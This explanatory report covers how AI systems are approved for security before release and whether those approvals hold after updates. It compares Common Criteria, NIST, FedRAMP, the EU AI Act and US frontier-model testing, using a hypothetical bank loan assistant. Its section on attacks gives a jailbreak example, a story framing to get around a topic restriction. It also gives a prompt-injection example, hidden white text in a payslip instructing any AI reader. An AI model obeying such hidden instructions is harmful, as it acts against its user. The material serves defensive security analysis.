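# Security approval of AI systems before release, and whether it holds after deployment

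## What a security approval of an AI system claims

A security approval is a formal decision that a system is secure enough to release or use. Governments and companies have made such decisions about firewalls, smart cards and operating systems for decades, and they now make them about AI systems. For example, a bank approves an assistant before its staff may use it, an agency authorizes a chatbot, or a developer decides that a new model is ready for the public. Most of the testing happens before the decision, but people then use the system for months or years. During that time the developer updates the model, staff find new uses for it and attackers study it, so an approval that was sound when granted may be out of date within months.

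### The wording of the claim

The most exact account of what reviewers establish comes from the Common Criteria, the international standard under which accredited laboratories test security products before governments buy them. According to Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a Common Criteria certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in one published document, by a prescribed method, and that a national body reviewed the laboratory's work. This definition follows the published standard, but the paper's judgements about practice are those of one evaluator, who worked at a single US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

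The approval covers only the evaluated configuration, which is the version tested and its settings. If a customer switches on a feature that the laboratory left off, the resulting configuration is not certified. The requirements narrow the claim further. Vendors choose what the laboratory will examine, and Patel points out that a product can be certified even though its most-used features were excluded from the evaluation.

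A security approval is also based on a threat model, which describes the attackers a system should withstand, including their access, skill and resources. Many Common Criteria evaluations consider an attacker with "basic attack potential", which Patel describes as limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel thinks this leaves out the attackers whom certified products attract. A buyer who hears that a laboratory did penetration testing probably imagines a more determined attacker. The date of the evaluation also matters, because testers start from the weaknesses published by then. No one promises that the product is free of vulnerabilities.

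For AI systems, the requirements are the weakest part of a security approval. If a firewall vendor lists twelve ways of encrypting a connection, an evaluator can try all twelve. A language model's behaviour is learned, and there is no such list to test it against. Patel treats the question of what a requirement for a learned component should assert as an open problem. A bank can require that its assistant never reveal one applicant's income to another, but its testers can try only a few thousand phrasings and must then argue that the results hold for all the others.

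### Who decides, and who carries the risk

People use the word "approved" for at least four different decisions.

A certificate is a published statement by an accredited body that a named product met stated requirements when examined. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, a national body approves the result, and the buyer bears the risk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs Canada's scheme, recommends certified products on its *Common Criteria* page, but tells purchasers that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty and should not be their only basis for judging risk.

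In an authorization to operate, a US government official accepts a system's risk in writing. The glossary entry *security authorization to operate*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. The official cannot hand this decision to a deputy, as NIST (2021) explains in a guide to the procedure, and cannot also be the system's owner. The official weighs the agency's need for the system against the remaining risk, so a system with known weaknesses can pass. The authorization usually includes terms and conditions, and the agency has to keep checking that the owner observes them. An authorization is more explicit about the remaining risk than a certificate, because a particular person has to say that the risk is acceptable. But some of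 that risk falls on members of the public, who had no part in accepting it.

Conformity assessment is the procedure in EU law for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. The EU's AI Act requires one for "high-risk" systems, and for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the company that provides the system carries out the assessment itself. Biometric systems are the exception. Their provider must bring in an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official standards or specifications, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and so assumes responsibility for compliance, according to the Commission's *Article 47* page. But someone else may suffer the harm, such as an applicant whom the system treats wrongly. These duties are not yet in force. For Annex III systems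 they start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

A developer's own decision to release a model is the least structured kind of approval. The company that built the model sets the tests, interprets the results and profits from the launch. Outside testers may advise it, but the company decides, while its customers and the public bear much of the risk. The release does not approve the model for a particular customer's purposes, because the developer never saw that customer's database, staff or documents.

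### An invented example: the loan assistant

A hypothetical bank builds an assistant for its loan officers. When an officer asks about an application, the assistant summarizes the papers and looks up the customer's history. It consists of a language model hosted by an outside provider, a document store, and a read-only connection to the customer database. The bank's security team tests the whole system and approves it in January.

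Seven parts of this assistant can change separately, and different people control them.

| Part | In the loan assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the learned numbers that determine how the model responds | The language model | The model provider |
| Hosted version: whatever the provider actually runs behind the service's address | The model together with the provider's own settings and checks | The model provider, possibly under an unchanged name |
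| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives with every request | "Summarize the application; do not recommend a decision" | The bank's developers |
| Filters: separate checks on what goes in and comes out | A check that removes full account numbers from replies | The bank or the provider |
| Tools: functions that the model can call | The database lookup | The bank's developers |
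| Retrieved documents: texts that the system fetches and passes to the model | Lending rules, payslips, letters | The bank's policy staff, and every applicant who uploads a file |
| Permissions: what each account may read or alter | The read-only database account | The bank's database administrators |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because people rarely think of uploading a payslip or editing an account's rights as releasing new software. A bank that buys a firewall can keep a copy of the certified version, but Patel notes that when a supplier hosts the only copy of a system and updates it continuously, the customer has no evaluated configuration to return to. A learned component also becomes a new version whenever its weights change, even if the supplier keeps the same name for it.

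Good test results for the model alone would not establish much about the security of the bank's system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong benchmark performance by a single model does not show that the system around it behaves correctly, because information and assumptions can get lost at each boundary between components. The paper is a research agenda rather than an experiment, and it concerns self-driving cars and drones, where the final boundary is physical, but the same reasoning applies to the bank. A model that declines to discuss other customers when a tester asks directly may still repeat their details if the document store gives it the wrong file.

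### Two attacks on language models

Attackers can go after the assistant by two routes, and a threat model has to say which of them it includes.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or hijacking of an AI system, such as refusal training or a filter. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, suppose a recipe website's assistant is allowed to talk only about cooking. It refuses when a visitor asks for a chess opening, but gives the moves when the visitor asks for a short story in which a baker explains the Sicilian Defence while kneading dough.

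In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them against its user's interest. For example, a loan applicant could add a line of white text to a payslip telling any AI that reads it to end its summary with a poem about the sea. The loan officer who asked for the summary would then get the poem too. The poem does no damage, but the applicant has changed the assistant's output without having an account on the bank's system or typing anything to the assistant. A security team that considered only dishonest employees would have tested for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection.

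### Four ways an approval fails to describe the running system

The most familiar reason an approval stops holding is that the system has changed. Sometimes the supplier changes it for good reasons. In September 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told users of a certified Citrix networking product to install a later build that fixed a vulnerability, and added that the later build was not certified. Sometimes the operator changes the system one setting at a time. Patel describes administrators who enable an old encryption method for a single outdated client, or turn something on while troubleshooting and never turn it off. They get no warning that they have left the evaluated configuration.

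A product's use or surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. Reviewers rely on assumptions about both. For instance, a vendor may declare that the customer's staff directory will handle logins, and the laboratory then assumes that logins work properly. If the customer replaces the directory with a weaker one, that assumption fails. The bank would also break an assumption if it opened its assistant to outside brokers after a review that covered only use by employees.

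Attackers may also learn something new. Suppose a researcher publishes a technique in April that nobody had in January. The bank is still running the same system for the same people, and its team was right about what attackers could do in January, but attackers now know more.

The remaining possibility is a latent flaw, a weakness already present at approval that the review did not find. Patel's bluntest example is a certified device for entering card PINs, which researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Unlike in the other three cases, the approval was already wrong on the day the certifiers issued it. The certificate was correct that they had examined the device, but people wrongly concluded from it that the device was secure.

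A latent flaw can be hard to distinguish from new attacker knowledge. ROCA, a weakness in how certain certified chips generated encryption keys, was in those chips from the start, but finding it took sophisticated cryptanalysis. One workable test is whether an attacker within the stated threat model could have succeeded on the approval date. In the paperclip case, such an attacker clearly could have. The same is probably true of ROCA, since some of the affected chips had passed a review that assumed highly capable attackers. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A phrasing that works in April on unchanged weights and settings would generally have worked in January, but whether anyone in the threat model could have come up with it by then is a matter of judgement.

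An expiry date, or a rule that every change triggers a new review, can catch an approval that has gone out of date. Neither is much help with a latent flaw that the first review missed, because a team that repeats the same review will probably miss it again. The period of exposure also differs, so the bank has to search its logs back to the update if a bad update caused the problem, and back to the first day of use if the flaw was latent.

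### What the January approval still covers

In March the provider updates the model. In May the bank adds a tool that can change customer records, so officers can correct an address without leaving the chat.

Read strictly, the January approval covers a configuration that nobody has run since March, but some of the evidence behind it still applies. The January jailbreak tests depended on the old weights, so they provide little evidence about the new ones. The finding that the lookup account could not write to the database still held in April, because the database enforces that limit whatever the model produces. The May tool needs an account that can write, which no January test covered. It also removes the security team's reason for tolerating some prompt injection in January, which was that the worst results were a misleading summary or a leaked record. With the new tool, a hidden line in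 a payslip might alter a customer's debt, and nobody on the team accepted that risk.

It is not clear whether either change would legally require a fresh assessment. If the assistant evaluated applicants' creditworthiness, the AI Act would class it as high-risk, and once the duties apply, a "substantial modification" would require a new conformity assessment. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affect compliance. The explanatory text on the Commission's *Recital 128* page is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance and any change of intended purpose. An unplanned tool that writes to customer records looks like a substantial modification under either wording. The March update may or may not qualify. The Act exempts pre-determined changes in systems that continue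 to learn in use, but a supplier replacing the model is hardly the system adapting itself. A bank that had written model updates into its January assessment might still argue that it foresaw this one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amending law on EUR-Lex, did not change the modification rule. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

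The bank knows about the May tool because its own developers built it, but it learns of the March update only if the provider tells it or someone notices that the answers have changed. The amended Act partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of a model specifies the information and technical access that the high-risk system's provider needs to comply.

Suppose that in June an administrator finds that the "read-only" lookup account could write to one table all along. The January test had tried every table except that one. Its result had seemed still valid after the model changed, but it was wrong before the provider or the bank changed anything, so the bank has five months of records to check.

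## How security schemes review a product in stages and renew its approval

The bank in the example tested its assistant once, in January, and had no rule for what to do when the provider changed the model in March or when its own developers added a tool in May. Public security schemes have such rules. Most take a product through similar stages: a design review, testing before release, and a decision by someone with the authority to approve it. The maker or the operator then monitors the product in use until a material change, an incident or an expiry date makes re-approval necessary. The schemes differ most in what happens after the decision.

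### How a product gets a Common Criteria certificate

Under the Common Criteria, the vendor first writes the security target, a document that states which part of the product the laboratory will examine and which security functions that part has. Many product categories also have a protection profile, a public list of requirements for, say, all network devices. In the US scheme, the security target must match the profile, requirement for requirement. Patel advises vendors to compare their product with the exact version of the profile before they sign a contract. The comparison takes one engineer about a week. If a required feature turns out later to be missing, the evaluation has to wait for a new release of the product.

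The laboratory's evaluators then unbox the product and follow the vendor's manual to reach the evaluated configuration. This does not always work, and Patel describes manuals that omit steps or use old names for menus the vendor renamed two versions ago, and evaluators who end up doing a factory reset. Once the product is running, they spend most of their time trying to make it do things it should refuse. They give it deliberately broken digital credentials and check that it rejects them for the right reason. They change a setting, restart the device and check that the setting survived. They also search public sources for known weaknesses and try attacks based on what they find.

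Reviewers at the national scheme read the laboratory's technical report. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues a certificate and publishes the security target and a certification report. The technical report stays private, so a buyer can find out what the laboratory examined but not much about how hard its evaluators tried. According to Patel, an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years.

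### Minor changes, major changes and new attacks

Because the certificate names one version, a developer that releases a new version uses a procedure called assurance continuity to extend the certificate to it. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, sets out the common rules. The developer describes the changes, identifies which of the original evidence they affect, and reruns its own tests. It then sends an impact analysis report to the body that issued the certificate, which decides whether the changes are minor or major.

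For minor changes, the certification body adds the new version to the certificate's public listing. A laboratory does not retest the product, but must review any changes to how the developer builds and delivers it. For major changes, a laboratory evaluates the new version, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate.

Whether a change is major or minor depends on whether the old grounds for confidence still hold, not on the size of the change. CCDB concedes that there is no fixed method for working this out. Adding or dropping a security requirement is a major change. Correcting typing errors in the paperwork is usually a minor one, and a bug fix can be either.

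Under the guidance, a change is probably minor if the vendor rewrites the list of threats that its product should withstand but leaves the requirements alone. A change to software outside the part that the laboratory examined is probably minor too, as long as the interface stays the same. Nobody wrote this guidance with language models in mind, but on a plain reading, a vendor that had certified only the filter around a model could replace the model and report a minor change, even though the filter's success depends heavily on what the model does with the inputs that get through.

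CCDB also treats a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, tells developers who have gone through maintenance several times to compare the latest version with the one originally certified, not just with the previous one. Maintenance generally stops two years after certification, though each scheme can lengthen or shorten that period.

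Maintenance provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the certificate was issued. A vendor that wants such assurance for an unchanged product can ask for a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory redoes the vulnerability analysis with current attack methods. If the product passes and the vendor publishes the result, the scheme extends the certificate. If it fails and the vendor keeps the report private, the scheme archives the certificate as no longer valid. If it fails and the vendor publishes the result, the certificate keeps its original end date, and the public learns what level of resistance the product reached.

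These incentives are sensible for vendors who have already asked. But under the rules, vendors decide whether to ask, and a vendor that expects its product to fail has a reason not to.

### Installing a patch or keeping the certified version

Patel writes that when a vendor releases a security patch, an operator can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its publicly known vulnerability. Users of the Citrix product mentioned earlier faced this choice. Assurance continuity should help, but a scheme takes longer to process a patch than attackers take to exploit the vulnerability.

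In New Zealand's rules for government agencies, the need for approval can conflict with the need to patch quickly. According to the security manual of GCSB (2025), the country's signals intelligence agency, agencies should apply critical patches as soon as possible, preferably within two days. But they must not patch high assurance products, the most sensitive equipment, until GCSB has approved the patch, so they can meet the two-day target for these products only if GCSB approves it in time.

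For most operators the patch is probably the better choice, because the hole is known to exist, while the patch only might break some other security function. The argument is weaker for an encryption device that protects state secrets, where a bad or forged update could do more damage than the hole. Operators whose contracts or procurement rules require the certified version may not be free to install the patch.

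Patel suggests that vendors can make the choice easier by designing updates to change the evaluated functions as little as possible, stating in the manual which updates preserve the evaluated configuration, and giving each device a command that reports whether it is still in that configuration. Standards bodies have also been working to address the problem, and in October 2022 a committee circulated a draft specification, ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022). None of this helps much with software that changes every week, because hardly anyone is still running a version by the time a laboratory has spent months evaluating it.

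### The NIST framework

US agencies approve a whole system in the place where they will use it, which makes changes in its surroundings easier to take into account. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, from December 2018, divides the work into seven steps:

1. Prepare: the agency assigns roles and decides how much risk it can tolerate.
2. Categorize: it works out how much harm a failure or a leak would cause.
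3. Select: it chooses protective measures, which NIST calls controls.
4. Implement: it puts them in place and documents how they work.
5. Assess: assessors check that the controls work as intended.
6. Authorize: a senior official accepts the remaining risk or refuses.
7. Monitor: the agency tracks changes and keeps checking the controls.

An agency normally goes through the steps in order the first time. After that, a change noticed during monitoring can send the system back to any earlier step.

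The authorizing official bases the decision on a package containing the security plan, the assessors' reports, and a list of known deficiencies with plans for correcting them. If the official refuses, NIST expects the system's owner to correct the deficiencies and resubmit the package. If the official accepts, the system receives either an authorization with an end date or an ongoing authorization, which has a schedule of reviews instead. *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from the US software consultancy Rise8, recommends a signed memorandum stating how often the official will review the system.

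Ongoing authorization is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. NIST wants the monitoring program to cover every control, and an official who doubts the program can instead set a maximum period for the authorization. If the authorization has no end date, officials reconsider the full decision mainly when something goes wrong, such as a breach or a breakdown in the monitoring.

Agencies also define events that trigger a review. The triggers NIST suggests include new information about threats, a rise in the number of deficiencies, changes in the supply chain, and significant changes to the system or its surroundings. It defines a significant change as one that is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". An upgraded application or a new way of processing information can qualify. A credible report that someone is targeting the agency can also qualify,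 even if the system itself has not changed. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, such a report would matter only if the vendor requested a re-assessment.

A change of authorizing official also triggers a review. The new official must read the file and either sign to accept the risk personally or start a new authorization. This rule seems useful because an approval could otherwise stay in force after everyone who understood why the agency granted it had left.

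The framework lets each agency set its own criteria for what counts as a significant change. NIST expects agencies to handle most changes through monitoring, and to test only the affected controls when they do reauthorize. This saves money, but it requires correctly identifying which controls a change affects.

### FedRAMP's notices of change

FedRAMP is the US program that assesses cloud services so that many agencies can rely on the same assessment. Cloud providers change their services constantly. They used to have to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Under the current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), issued in June, providers must classify each significant change, and the amount of notice depends on the class.

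| Class of change | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Regular patching, or code that applies normal fixes |
| Adaptive | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |
| Transformative | Send initial plans 30 business days before starting and final plans 10 business days before, then report within 5 business days of finishing and again of verifying | A new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way, such as training on it |
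| Change of certification class | Get a new assessment | Moving the whole service to a different impact level |

A provider that gives notice of a planned change needs advance approval only if FedRAMP has made this a condition of a corrective action plan or a similar agreement. An agency that dislikes the change can reconsider its own authorization. In an emergency, the provider may make even a transformative change first, then send the notices and do the assessment afterwards. FedRAMP can ask to see the provider's records of how it classified each change.

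The two AI examples depend on what happens to customer data, which is a reasonable concern but only part of the problem with language models. Suppose a provider adds a model that is easier to hijack with hidden instructions than the existing ones, without sending data anywhere new. The provider could fairly call the change adaptive. It would have to check afterwards that existing functions still work and report any new risk it found, but agencies might use the model for two weeks before hearing about it.

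FedRAMP has an older track, Rev5, and a newer one, 20x. In February, FedRAMP (2026) set a goal for most Rev5 providers to adopt the new change process by the end of 2026. The process becomes mandatory for them on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until June. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027 and will keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

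The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed under its own name. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The word "appropriate" leaves a good deal to the provider's judgement. The system must also resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article names some attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

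The provider must test the system before release against metrics it defined beforehand. If it then does the conformity assessment itself, it checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match that documentation. Neither the testing nor this assessment has to include an attack on the system by an outsider.

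The provider's own declaration has no expiry date. A certificate from a notified body lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in products such as machinery. The body can extend it after a re-assessment.

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and checking that the system still complies. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks they notice. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

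Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. Systems that continue to learn after release are exempt only if the provider settled the changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a lender's scoring model might retrain itself every month on new repayment records. The monthly versions need no new assessment if the lender documented the retraining and its limits at the start, but the exemption would not cover the model if the lender began feeding it social media posts.

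The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers. Most systems in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company can therefore avoid the first assessment for years by leaving an old system's design unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer.

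### Testing twice, and supporting a product for years

The AI Act barely covers the handover of a finished model from one company to another. ETSI, a European standards body, addresses it in EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI models and systems. The standard requires developers to test whatever they release, and requires the organization that operates the system to test it again before deployment, with the developer's help. ETSI also wants developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing. They should help operators prepare for model changes too, for instance by offering a preview or keeping separate versions available. No authority issues approval decisions under EN 304 223, so it matters only where a contract, a buyer or a regulator requires it.

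The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, with some exceptions such as medical devices and cars. After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, as in the AI Act, but the law's explanatory text says that a security update which only reduces risk does not normally count as one. A manufacturer can therefore normally fix a vulnerability without jeopardizing the product's approval, which avoids the choice between patching and keeping approval that troubles users of Common Criteria products. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

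A five-year support period is long for AI. A manufacturer can promise to fix ordinary software for that long, but nobody has a general fix for jailbreaks, and the language model inside a product may be obsolete after two years.

### Approving change in advance

Two regimes outside ordinary IT security are designed for products that will change, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies one of them to medical devices. A device maker normally has to make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker asks the FDA to approve certain future changes together with the device.

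The plan describes each change, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release it, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one on a specified set of scans. The plan allows the maker to release the new version without going back to the FDA only if it passes this test. A change outside the plan follows the normal rules, and a change to the plan itself usually needs a new submission.

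This is broader than the AI Act's exemption because it does not require the device to learn on its own after release. It works best where the maker controls the model and can measure errors against known answers. It suits security less well, because a test that the maker and the FDA agreed on last year contains last year's attacks, and a model could pass it while being vulnerable to a newer one. A security plan would need a way to add attacks to the test, but then the regulator would no longer know exactly what it had approved.

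Under UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity in road vehicles, a carmaker needs a certificate for its cyber security management system before it can get approval for a type of vehicle. This system consists of the processes by which the carmaker identifies risks, tests vehicles, watches for attacks and responds to them. The certificate lasts for at most three years. At least once a year, the carmaker must report its monitoring results to the approval authority and confirm that the protections in its vehicles still work. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority can also withdraw the approvals of the vehicle types that depend on it.

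A carmaker also has to notify the authority of changes to a vehicle type that affect its cybersecurity, and the authority can ask for further tests. If a car's protections stop working even though the car hasn't changed, this should show up in the annual report. The weakness is that the authority learns about most problems from the company that would have to pay for a recall. A later section covers whether AI developers should have certificates of this kind.

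### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Object of approval | Trigger for re-approval | Expiry | Who watches in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in one configuration | A major change; the vendor may also request a re-assessment against new attacks | A date set by the scheme; maintenance generally ends after two years | Nobody has the job of watching how customers configure it |
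| NIST framework | A system in its surroundings, with its remaining risk | A significant change, a breach, failed monitoring; a new official must also accept the risk | An end date, or regular reviews instead | The agency |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service for use by agencies | A change of certification class; other significant changes need at most a notice | Existing Rev5 certifications last until at least the end of 2028 | The provider and the agencies |
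| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system for an intended purpose | A substantial modification | None for a provider's own declaration; four or five years at most for a notified body's certificate | The provider, deployers and national authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product with digital elements | A substantial modification | None for a manufacturer's own declaration; support usually lasts at least five years | The manufacturer and national authorities |
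| FDA change plan | A medical device and specified future changes | A significant change outside the plan | No fixed date | The manufacturer and the FDA |
| UN Regulation 155 | The carmaker's management system and each vehicle type | A relevant change to the vehicle, or loss of the management certificate | Three years at most for the management certificate | The carmaker, which reports at least yearly to the authority |

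As the column on triggers shows, most of these schemes respond to changes in the product. A new attack on an unchanged product is considered only through monitoring or a voluntary request. NIST is the clearest exception, because it lists new threat information as a separate trigger. The missing trigger for new attacks is probably the most serious gap for language models, because new jailbreaks appear far more often than new ways of breaking into a smart card. Developers of the largest models have their own procedures for handling new attacks, which the next section describes.

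### The loan assistant's March and May changes

NIST wrote its framework for federal agencies, but a bank can use it too. Suppose the bank's head of operations acted as authorizing official in January and accepted the assistant's remaining risk in writing.

The March model update fits several of NIST's triggers because it upgrades a component and changes the supply chain. The bank would start with an impact analysis, then repeat the January tests of the model's behaviour but not those of the database permissions, for the reasons given earlier. The filter needs new tests because the new model may write account numbers in a form the filter doesn't recognize. If the results are as good as in January, the official can simply record that the risk remains acceptable.

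All of this assumes that the bank knows about the update. If the provider followed FedRAMP's rules, it might class a new model as an adaptive change and notify the bank as late as 10 business days after finishing it, or call a small update a normal fix and send no notice. The bank would do better to insist in January on a fixed model version, or at least to run the same few hundred test questions every night and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

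The May tool is a clearer case because it changes how the assistant processes information and replaces the read-only account. Assessors would have to test the new account and try to trigger the tool with text hidden in a payslip. The official would then have to accept or refuse a risk that nobody had accepted in January. One likely outcome is a conditional authorization, for example one requiring a loan officer to confirm every change on a separate screen.

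For the AI Act, suppose that all this happens in 2028, after the duties have begun, and that the assistant helps evaluate creditworthiness. The bank is both provider and deployer because it built the assistant for its own use.

Unless the bank could argue that its January assessment had foreseen the March update, it would have to check whether the update affects compliance with Article 15, using much the same tests as under the NIST framework. A clear drop in resistance to manipulation would point to a substantial modification. If the results stayed the same, the bank could record why it saw no need for a new assessment, but Article 72 would still require it to keep monitoring the new model.

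The May tool would almost certainly need a new conformity assessment before officers could use it. The bank would revise its risk analysis and technical documentation, test the tool, repeat the internal checks and sign a new declaration. If the bank had bought the assistant from a software company and added the tool itself, Article 25 would make the bank the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

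Under either set of rules, the bank itself decides whether the change is large enough to matter. Under the NIST framework, the head of operations would have to personally sign to accept the risk. Under the AI Act, the bank's financial supervisor could ask for the documentation, but might not do so until a customer complained about a debt that had changed overnight.

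## How frontier AI models are reviewed before release and checked afterwards

Before the bank's provider updated its model in March, it had to decide for itself that the new version was ready. If the new version was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, a government testing body may also have examined it. Developers in the US and Britain submit models for such testing voluntarily and make the release decision themselves. Nobody in either country certifies a frontier model the way a Common Criteria body certifies a firewall. The binding rules come from the EU and a few US states, and they mainly require developers to test their models, document the results and report serious incidents.

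### What a model can do and what it can withstand

"Security testing" can mean two kinds of test. A capability test measures the harm a model could do to others. For example, testers might give it the code of a web browser and see whether it can find an unknown flaw and build a working attack. A resistance test measures how well the model withstands attacks, such as a user trying to jailbreak it or a web page trying to hijack it with a prompt injection.

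A good result in one test is no evidence of a good result in the other. A small model that could not break into any system might still follow every instruction hidden in a payslip. Testers also tend to switch safeguards off when they measure capability, because they want to know the worst an attacker could do with the model after defeating them. Their result describes a configuration no customer will run, so the bank's security team would learn little from it about whether a loan applicant can hijack the assistant.

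Resistance to jailbreaks matters less when a model is less capable. If a model cannot write a working attack even with its safeguards off, a jailbreak will not make it a hacking threat, so a low capability result can justify release almost by itself as far as hacking is concerned. After a high result, someone has to show that the safeguards hold, which is much harder.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who can stop a release |
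|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Capability to carry out cyberattacks | Only the developer |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing center | Mainly capability, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Only the developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Capability, resistance, and what a model does without being asked | Only the developer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability, then whether the safeguards are good enough for it | OpenAI |
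| White House Accord (US) | Whether the developer's own controls work | Only the developer |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Both, through tests that the developer must run | The developer; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides whether a model is above the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as a model above that threshold.

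A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, before attackers have similar models. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public release.

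The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. These provisions seem designed to give defenders a head start. They are less suited to judging whether a model is fit for release, and the order explicitly rules out using them as the basis for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. The NSA could tell a developer that it found a model alarming, but the order gives it no power to block the release. The order also doesn't provide for testing a model again after release, so an improved version gets a new review only if its developer asks for one.

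The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that agencies will collect sensitive details about models in one place, which could attract attackers.

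The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, though not under this order, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme presumably takes that into account.

### The dispute over secret criteria

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive capability. They would apply only to US developers' top products and exempt cheaper software, according to Politico interviews cited by Semafor.

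Officials discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Most smaller developers had no such preview, and they objected. In September, more than 25 organizations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies because everyone else has to work without knowing the rules (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

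One complaint is unfairness to small companies. Another is that outsiders cannot tell whether the test is any good. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. If the benchmark consisted mostly of attacks on office networks, a new model that was exceptionally good at attacking industrial controllers might fall below the threshold, and the agencies would have no reason to ask for early access.

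A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy. He accepts that the public would not tolerate secret tests for drugs or cars, but thinks the comparison assumes a more mature science than exists. In his view, nobody fully understands how language models work or expects to be able to certify one as safe, so there is little of substance to hide yet. The review instead gives the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could be valuable for attack as well as defence and which a government would want to keep private anyway.

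This argument has some merit for the test tasks. If officials published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the NSA thinks a model can carry out. The argument is weaker for hiding the threshold. OpenAI publishes a description of the cyber capability it regards as critical, and that description gives attackers no instructions. Common Criteria schemes similarly publish their requirements but keep the laboratory's technical report private. The point that no model can be certified as safe is a reason not to treat the NSA's review as a certificate, but it does not explain why outsiders shouldn't check the review.

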